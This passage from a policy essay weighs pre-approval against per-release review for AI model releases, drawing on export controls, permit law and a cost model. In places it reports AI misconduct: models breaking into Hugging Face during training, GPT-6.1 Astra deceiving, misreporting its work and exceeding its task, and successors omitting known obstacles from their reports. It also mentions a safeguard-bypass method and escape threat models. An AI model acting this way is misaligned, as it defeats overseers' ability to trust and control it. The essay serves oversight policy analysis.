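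Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the method more than 99% of the time, but it also refuses more harmless requests. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Public access to Fable returned the next day. The restrictions had lasted 18 days, a figure that Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) also gives.

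Critics objected more to how the government used this power than to its having it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government published neither the order nor its legal basis, and that nobody knew why it had singled out Anthropic. Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, argues that companies should be able to know the rules in advance and that the government should treat similar models alike. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift the restrictions.

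The legal basis also looked weak once Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreign nationals everywhere. It is also unclear whether letting someone send questions to a model counts as exporting it. Anthropic didn't challenge the order in court. The challenge came from a customer, Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access.

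The government may have had good reason to act quickly and to keep the details of the method secret until Anthropic had blocked it. That doesn't explain why it also withheld the order's legal basis and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. When the suspension ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). If Fable later contributes to an attack, Anthropic could point to that approval, but outsiders can't tell what the government approved or which standard it used.

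### What agreed grounds would have changed

Agreed grounds for withdrawal would have given both sides a specific question to answer. Anthropic and several partners have since proposed scoring each way around a model's safeguards on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily others could find it

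If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon method would have scored very low on the first point. An independent verifier could have repeated those tests within days. Officials who still thought the method dangerous would have had to explain why, and perhaps also why they weren't acting against the other models. Agreed grounds could also have allowed a narrower order. The report was about Fable's safeguards, but the government also took Mythos away from security partners who were meant to have fewer safeguards.

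A condition for lifting the suspension would have mattered just as much. For example, the agreement could have required access to be restored once the verifier confirmed that a new filter blocked the method in 99% of attempts. Anthropic would then have known from the first day what to build, and customers could have better estimated how long the suspension would last.

An agreement with one regulator doesn't stop another agency from using its own powers, though. Commerce acted under export-control law, which Congress has largely exempted from the usual requirements for notice and judicial review. Pre-approval from an AI regulator would have given Anthropic little protection unless Congress had also limited Commerce's powers under that law.

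Anthropic's draft federal bill, which became public in October, would do that. Only Commerce could seek to stop a model, and it would need a judge's approval, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) sets out the grounds in more detail. The table compares them with two bills in Congress:

| Proposal | Who can stop a model | Grounds | Check on the decision |
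|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce Secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk | A hearing if the developer asks for one |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | A reported incident | Consultation with Commerce and intelligence officials |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | A near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control | The judge decides first |

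The June order would probably have failed under Anthropic's draft, because a judge would have wanted evidence that the Amazon method could cause harm on that scale. But the draft would protect Anthropic itself from another such order, and its list of three causes is risky because Commerce couldn't use this power to stop a model that turned out to be dangerous in a fourth way.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* proposes a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Such a power would suit dangers that nobody listed in the agreed conditions. The government could restrict a model immediately, but the order would lapse after, say, two weeks unless the government published its reasons and persuaded a judge.

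Pre-approval makes clear rules for withdrawal more important because it gives the developer more to lose. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, advise regulators to define exactly what an approval entitles a developer to and when that entitlement begins. A developer whose update has met every trigger has a much stronger claim to release it than one that has only applied for a review, and could argue that the government must give it notice and a hearing before withdrawing permission.

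The approval could avoid much of this dispute by requiring different levels of evidence for two decisions. Credible evidence of a missed danger, such as the hospital death, would be enough to pause automatic permission and send the next update to full review. Withdrawing the current version from customers would require stronger evidence, because hospitals and other businesses may already depend on it.

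## When pre-approval does better than per-release review, and when worse

Clear liability and a quick way to withdraw an approval limit the damage from a mistake, but a regulator still has to decide which releases to approve in advance. The decision depends on how much work and delay pre-approval would save, and how many more unsafe releases it would let through. Legal scholars have studied similar choices in other fields for decades.

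### Rules, standards and permits

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares two ways of writing a law. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, because lawmakers decide in advance how fast is too fast. A ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards whether a driver's speed was excessive. A good rule takes more work to write, since lawmakers have to study the question first, but a standard takes more work each time a driver, police officer or judge has to interpret it. Rules therefore tend to take less work overall for things that happen often and in much the same way, and standards for things that are rare or varied.

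Conditional pre-approval resembles a rule, and per-release review resembles a standard. But in Kaplow's analysis, courts apply standards to conduct that has already happened, whereas a release reviewer judges a finished version before anyone outside can use it. Per-release review can therefore prevent harm in a way that an ordinary standard can't. Kaplow also distinguishes when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. A plan written in advance can contain many careful tests, while a per-release reviewer may run only one crude test.

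*The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) applies similar reasoning to government permits. With a general permit, an agency approves a whole category of activity before anyone applies, and people may go ahead unless the agency withdraws its permission. With a specific permit, the activity is illegal until the agency has studied the applicant's project. The agency does most of its work on a general permit at the start, which is also when the public can comment and opponents can go to court.

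Biber and Ruhl suggest starting with how much harm the activity could do and how much one instance differs from another:

| | Instances are much alike | Instances vary a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk of harm** | General permit | Something in between |
| **High risk of harm** | Something in between | Specific permit |

An agency can then adjust for other considerations, such as the burden on small businesses. Biber and Ruhl advise against choosing a general permit for only one such reason, especially political resistance to regulation. In their terms, conditional pre-approval falls between a general permit and a specific one, because it covers many releases but only from one developer and one reviewed version.

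### Nationwide permits for building in water

Anyone who wants to put dredged or fill material into federally protected rivers, lakes or wetlands in the US needs permission from the Army Corps of Engineers. Since 1977 the Corps has issued general permits, called nationwide permits, for common projects such as boat ramps. The activities each permit covers must be similar and do only minimal environmental harm, both individually and combined. The current 57 permits took effect in March 2026 and expire after five years.

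*Reissuance and Modification of Nationwide Permits* (U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, 2026) reports that the Corps took an average of 55 days to process a notice under a nationwide permit in fiscal year 2024, compared with 253 days for a standard individual permit. Some of the difference is because bigger and more complicated projects need individual permits. But the faster answer also encourages builders to make their projects less harmful so that they qualify. An AI developer might similarly leave a risky new tool out of an update so that the update stays within the permitted range.

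Sapp, Lipscomb and Burdette (2016), in *General Permits*, accept Biber and Ruhl's argument in theory but say that agencies such as the Corps often abuse general permits in practice. Two of the three worked for an environmental group, the Southern Environmental Law Center. For example, the Corps counts each distant water crossing on a pipeline as a separate project, so a pipeline hundreds of miles long can fit a broad permit category meant for projects that do minimal harm. An AI developer could likewise split a major change into several small updates, which is one way gradual losses can add up.

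### A simple cost model

Pre-approval costs less overall than per-release review when the savings are greater than the expected harm from the extra unsafe releases:

n × r − (F + n × c) > n × p × d × H

- n is the number of releases.
- r is the cost of review and delay for each release under per-release review.
- F is the cost of preparing and approving the plan.
- c is the cost of testing each release under the plan.
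- p is the chance that a release is unsafe.
- d is how much more likely the plan is to miss an unsafe release than a fresh review would be.
- H is the average harm from an unsafe release.

Suppose a company makes 12 releases in a year, and each would cost 4 units to review and delay, or 48 in total. A plan costs 10 units plus 0.5 per release, or 16 in total, so it saves 32 units. Each release has a 2% chance of being unsafe. A fresh review would miss 20% of unsafe releases and the plan would miss 50%, a difference of 30 percentage points. The expected number of extra unsafe releases is:

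12 × 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.072

That is about one every 14 years. Dividing the 32 units by 0.072 gives a break-even harm of about 444 units per unsafe release. If a unit is $1 million, pre-approval is worthwhile as long as an unsafe release does less than about $444 million of harm on average.

All these figures are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them:

| Change to the example | Units saved | Extra unsafe releases | Break-even harm |
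|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 0.072 | 444 |
| 3 releases instead of 12 | 0.5 | 0.018 | 28 |
| 10% of releases are unsafe | 32 | 0.36 | 89 |
| The plan is only 5 points more likely to miss one | 32 | 0.012 | 2,667 |
| A full review costs 1 unit instead of 4 | −4 | 0.072 | None, because the plan costs more |

More releases help to justify the work that goes into the plan only if each one saves more than the harm it is expected to add. Each release saves 3.5 units and adds 0.006 expected unsafe releases, so if an unsafe release does more than about 583 units of harm, no number of releases can make this plan worthwhile.

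The saving also shrinks whenever an update fails a trigger or falls outside the permitted range, because the company then needs a full review. If that happens to eight of the twelve updates, the saving disappears. Sampling error makes full reviews more likely, since a safe update can fail a test by chance.

Nobody has good estimates of how often frontier releases are unsafe or how often each kind of review would miss the problem. A hurried reviewer might miss more than a carefully designed set of tests, in which case pre-approval would be both cheaper and safer. It also matters who weighs the savings against the risks, because the developer gets much of the savings while other people may suffer most of the harm. A plan that is profitable for the company could therefore still leave the public worse off.

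### When one mistake affects every release

The two approaches fail in different ways, which the average doesn't show. Suppose the coding assistant develops a flaw in January that stays in every later version. If each fresh review has an independent 50% chance of finding it, reviewers have about an 88% chance of finding it by the third release. A plan that doesn't test for the flaw will miss it all year. By the time someone notices, the company may have no recent safe version to go back to.

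Reviewers often reuse tests and repeat each other's mistakes, so the advantage of fresh reviews is smaller than this calculation suggests. A shared plan is also easier to repair, because once the regulator adds the missing test, that test protects every later release.

A mistake in preparing the plan can also disrupt everyone who relies on it. In April 2020 a federal court in Montana struck down Nationwide Permit 12, which covered pipelines and other utility lines, because the Corps had renewed it without a required consultation about endangered species. The court soon limited its order to new oil and gas pipelines, and in July the Supreme Court suspended the order for every project except the Keystone XL pipeline. Sive, Paget & Riesel's *Army Corps reissues and modifies nationwide permits adding one new permit* explains that the 2026 permits include a severability clause, meant to keep the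 rest in force if a court strikes down one part. A pre-approval could include a similar clause. If a cyberattack test turned out to be faulty, for example, permission would be suspended for updates that affect coding but not for unrelated ones.

Irreversible harm is harder to fit into the model. OpenAI could undo the sycophantic GPT-4o update in about a day, but nobody can recall a stolen model or undo a pandemic. If an unsafe release could do a million units of harm, the example plan would be worthwhile only if it led to fewer than 0.000032 extra unsafe releases a year, or about one every 31,000 years. Developers have released far too few frontier models for anyone to estimate such a low rate from experience.

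For dangers on that scale, it is more useful to ask which mistake people could correct later. A developer that waits too long can still release the model, so this question usually favours more review. But delay can also do permanent damage, for instance if criminals attack a hospital that is waiting for an update to fix a security flaw.

### Five kinds of release

The two questions from Biber and Ruhl, about harm and variation, give different answers for different AI releases:

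| Release | Possible harm | Variation | Better approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine fine-tune | Usually limited and reversible | Low if the data and training method stay similar | Pre-approval |
| New model generation | High | High | Per-release review |
| New internet access for an agent | High, including to people who don't use the agent | Depends on what the agent can do online | A full review first, then pre-approval for small additions |
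| Open weights | High for a very capable model, and irreversible | High, because anyone can modify the model | Per-release review |
| Internal use | High for the most capable models | Low for familiar tasks, high for new ones | Pre-approval for monitored tasks, with a review when access or capability grows |

**A routine fine-tune** is the strongest case for pre-approval. The coding assistant is updated every month, so the work of preparing one plan covers many releases, and the company can restore an earlier version if something goes wrong. But the GPT-4o update also looked routine and still went wrong, so the plan should permit only a narrow range of changes.

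**A new model generation** changes too much at once for pre-approval, and there are usually too few in a year to justify the work of writing a plan. In August 2026 OpenAI tested Astra, then its next model, and could not rule out that it had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in the company's safety policy. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* explains that a model at this level could, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks without human help. OpenAI paused some of its internal work on the model.

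OpenAI first wrote that policy in 2023, so a condition set long in advance did help catch the danger. But OpenAI still had to decide what protection a model with Astra's abilities needed, and it could do that much better once it had the model to study.

**New internet access** can let an agent harm people who never agreed to use it. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI decided to train its frontier models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated system, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This precaution applies to training, when the company knows least about how a model will behave, and doesn't rule out internet access for finished products.

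The regulator could fully review the coding assistant's access to a few sites with programming manuals, then let the company add similar sites without another review. The company should need a new review before letting the assistant log in to accounts, send messages or spend money.

**Open weights** leave the regulator with little to enforce after release. Anyone who has downloaded the model can keep using it after an approval expires, and can remove its safeguards through further training. The reviewer should therefore try to remove the safeguards before release, with the methods and budget of a determined attacker. A small update to an already public model may deserve a lighter review if it adds little dangerous ability, because people would still have the earlier version if the update were withheld.

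**Internal use** is easy for outsiders to overlook, and *Certified Safe* lists it as one way a company could evade an approval system. A developer's staff may use many intermediate versions before one reaches the public, so an outside review of each would be very slow. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that could block internal use.

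OpenAI has also shown that it can stop internal work when it finds a problem. Its *Path to Astra* says the company paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and held back some larger runs for longer, restarting one on 28 August. A pre-approval could turn such practices into conditions that an outside verifier checks. The verifier would need the company's activity logs, because internal work has no customers to notice a problem.

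### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that internal tests had found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the task it was allowed to do without checking first.

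GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous model on two safety evaluations, which Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* could not identify. But NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* mentions progress on "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task gets hard. A model that gives up less easily may also be more willing to push past a limit, so progress on one measure can come with a decline on another.

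The case supports testing each release, because OpenAI found the problem in this version before any customer had it. It is weaker evidence about who should do the testing, since OpenAI tested voluntarily. A pre-approval could also have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra if the triggers had covered honest reporting and staying within the task, and had compared the model with its predecessor. Without those triggers, the model might have qualified for release.

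Even the right triggers might not have been strict enough. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off and said that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". That sounds like a close decision, and Astra might have passed if the conditions had allowed a fixed margin for small declines.

After shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI found that its next two models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. The blogger thezvi quotes this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI released both models anyway. If a decline on any measure had triggered a full review, both would have received one, which may have been sensible given why the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

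Version numbers would have been a poor guide to which models needed review. OpenAI released the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol while holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the smaller model with its successor.

The delay was fairly short. OpenAI had originally planned to release a new Astra model in October, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers therefore waited between 17 and 47 extra days, depending on the planned October date.

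### The dispute over vetting every model

No US law required GPT-6.1 Astra to pass the tests, so OpenAI could have released it despite the results. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that the government should make vetting mandatory for every new frontier model and keep any that fail off the market. A company can leave a voluntary programme at any time, and the government responds to problems case by case. His main example is the June order against Fable 5, which did not come from a systematic evaluation. He doubts that officials would have treated a similar OpenAI model the same way.

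Sexton would let either CAISI or licensed private verifiers do the vetting. CAISI could use classified information more easily, but the White House might interfere with its decisions. Private verifiers would be further from politics but might go easy on the companies that pay them. He criticises the FRONTIER Act for not requiring this vetting before release. With either approach, he wants CAISI to have at least $100 million a year, several times its current budget.

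The history of drug regulation offers some support for making companies prove a product is safe before they sell it. In 1937 the drug company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid medicine after testing only its flavour, appearance and smell. It contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* recounts that Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence that new drugs were safe. The FDA at first had only 60 days to reject a drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. But Massengill had checked its medicine before release, just not for toxicity, and a mandatory review would fail in the same way if the reviewer overlooked the main danger.

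Sexton admits that delay is a serious drawback, because agencies can take years to act. He cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026, years after people in Europe and Asia began using it. An AI model held up that long would be obsolete.

Delay can also keep people on a less secure version. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists attempts to get around its safeguards much better than GPT-5.6 Sol does. A longer review of Astra would have left customers with Sol's weaker safeguards, but it would also have kept a more capable model away from attackers.

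Competition makes it harder for developers to be cautious. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says that pausing its training put it at a disadvantage, and that it decided to pause without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. If every developer faced the same mandatory review, a careful company would lose less ground to its rivals, but the public would still have to wait longer for useful models.

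Smaller developers may find either approach difficult. Biber and Ruhl note that a permit's fixed costs burden small businesses most. A company with 12 releases a year can recover the 10 units its plan requires, but one with two releases can't. The Corps avoids this problem by writing one permit for everyone. An AI regulator could similarly publish a standard plan for common changes, though each developer would still need its own reviewed reference version.

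Sexton's proposal is compatible with some pre-approval. He wants an independent evaluation before each new frontier model launches and continuing oversight afterwards. A regulator could use the pre-launch evaluation to approve both a reference version and a narrow range of updates to it.

### Mixed schemes

The Corps gives general permission but can still review some projects individually. Some nationwide permits require builders to send a notice before they start. A Corps engineer can then add conditions or, if the project might do more than minimal harm, require an individual permit. In most cases, the builder may begin if the Corps hasn't replied within 45 days of receiving a complete notice.

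An AI regulator could copy the power to demand a full review, but the period for using it should start only once the verifier has confirmed every trigger. The regulator would then have a few days to look for anything the triggers did not cover.

Another approach is to save full reviews for large increases in capability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, propose that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to exceed a set capability limit. To pass the first limit, a company would mainly have to show that people can monitor the model. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. The proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits.

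OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, or how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a trigger. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from internal code. OpenAI suggests using other evaluations as well, and a regulator would need them.

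A regulator could also review some releases in full even when they meet every trigger. The main benefit is that a reviewer who finds a flaw in the plan can correct it for every later release. In the cost example, three full reviews a year would cost 12 units and reduce the saving from 32 to 20. If mistakes were unrelated to each other, this would be poor value, because the three reviews would prevent only 0.018 unsafe releases on average. The regulator should choose the releases without warning, so that the company can't put its riskiest changes in releases it knows won't be fully reviewed.

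Too many individual checks can undo the advantage of a general approval. Biber and Ruhl warn that if an agency examines each use of a general permit closely enough, a court may treat its decision as a separate order, which would bring additional procedures and a right to sue. A law on pre-approval would need to define how closely the regulator can examine an update before the developer and the public gain those rights.
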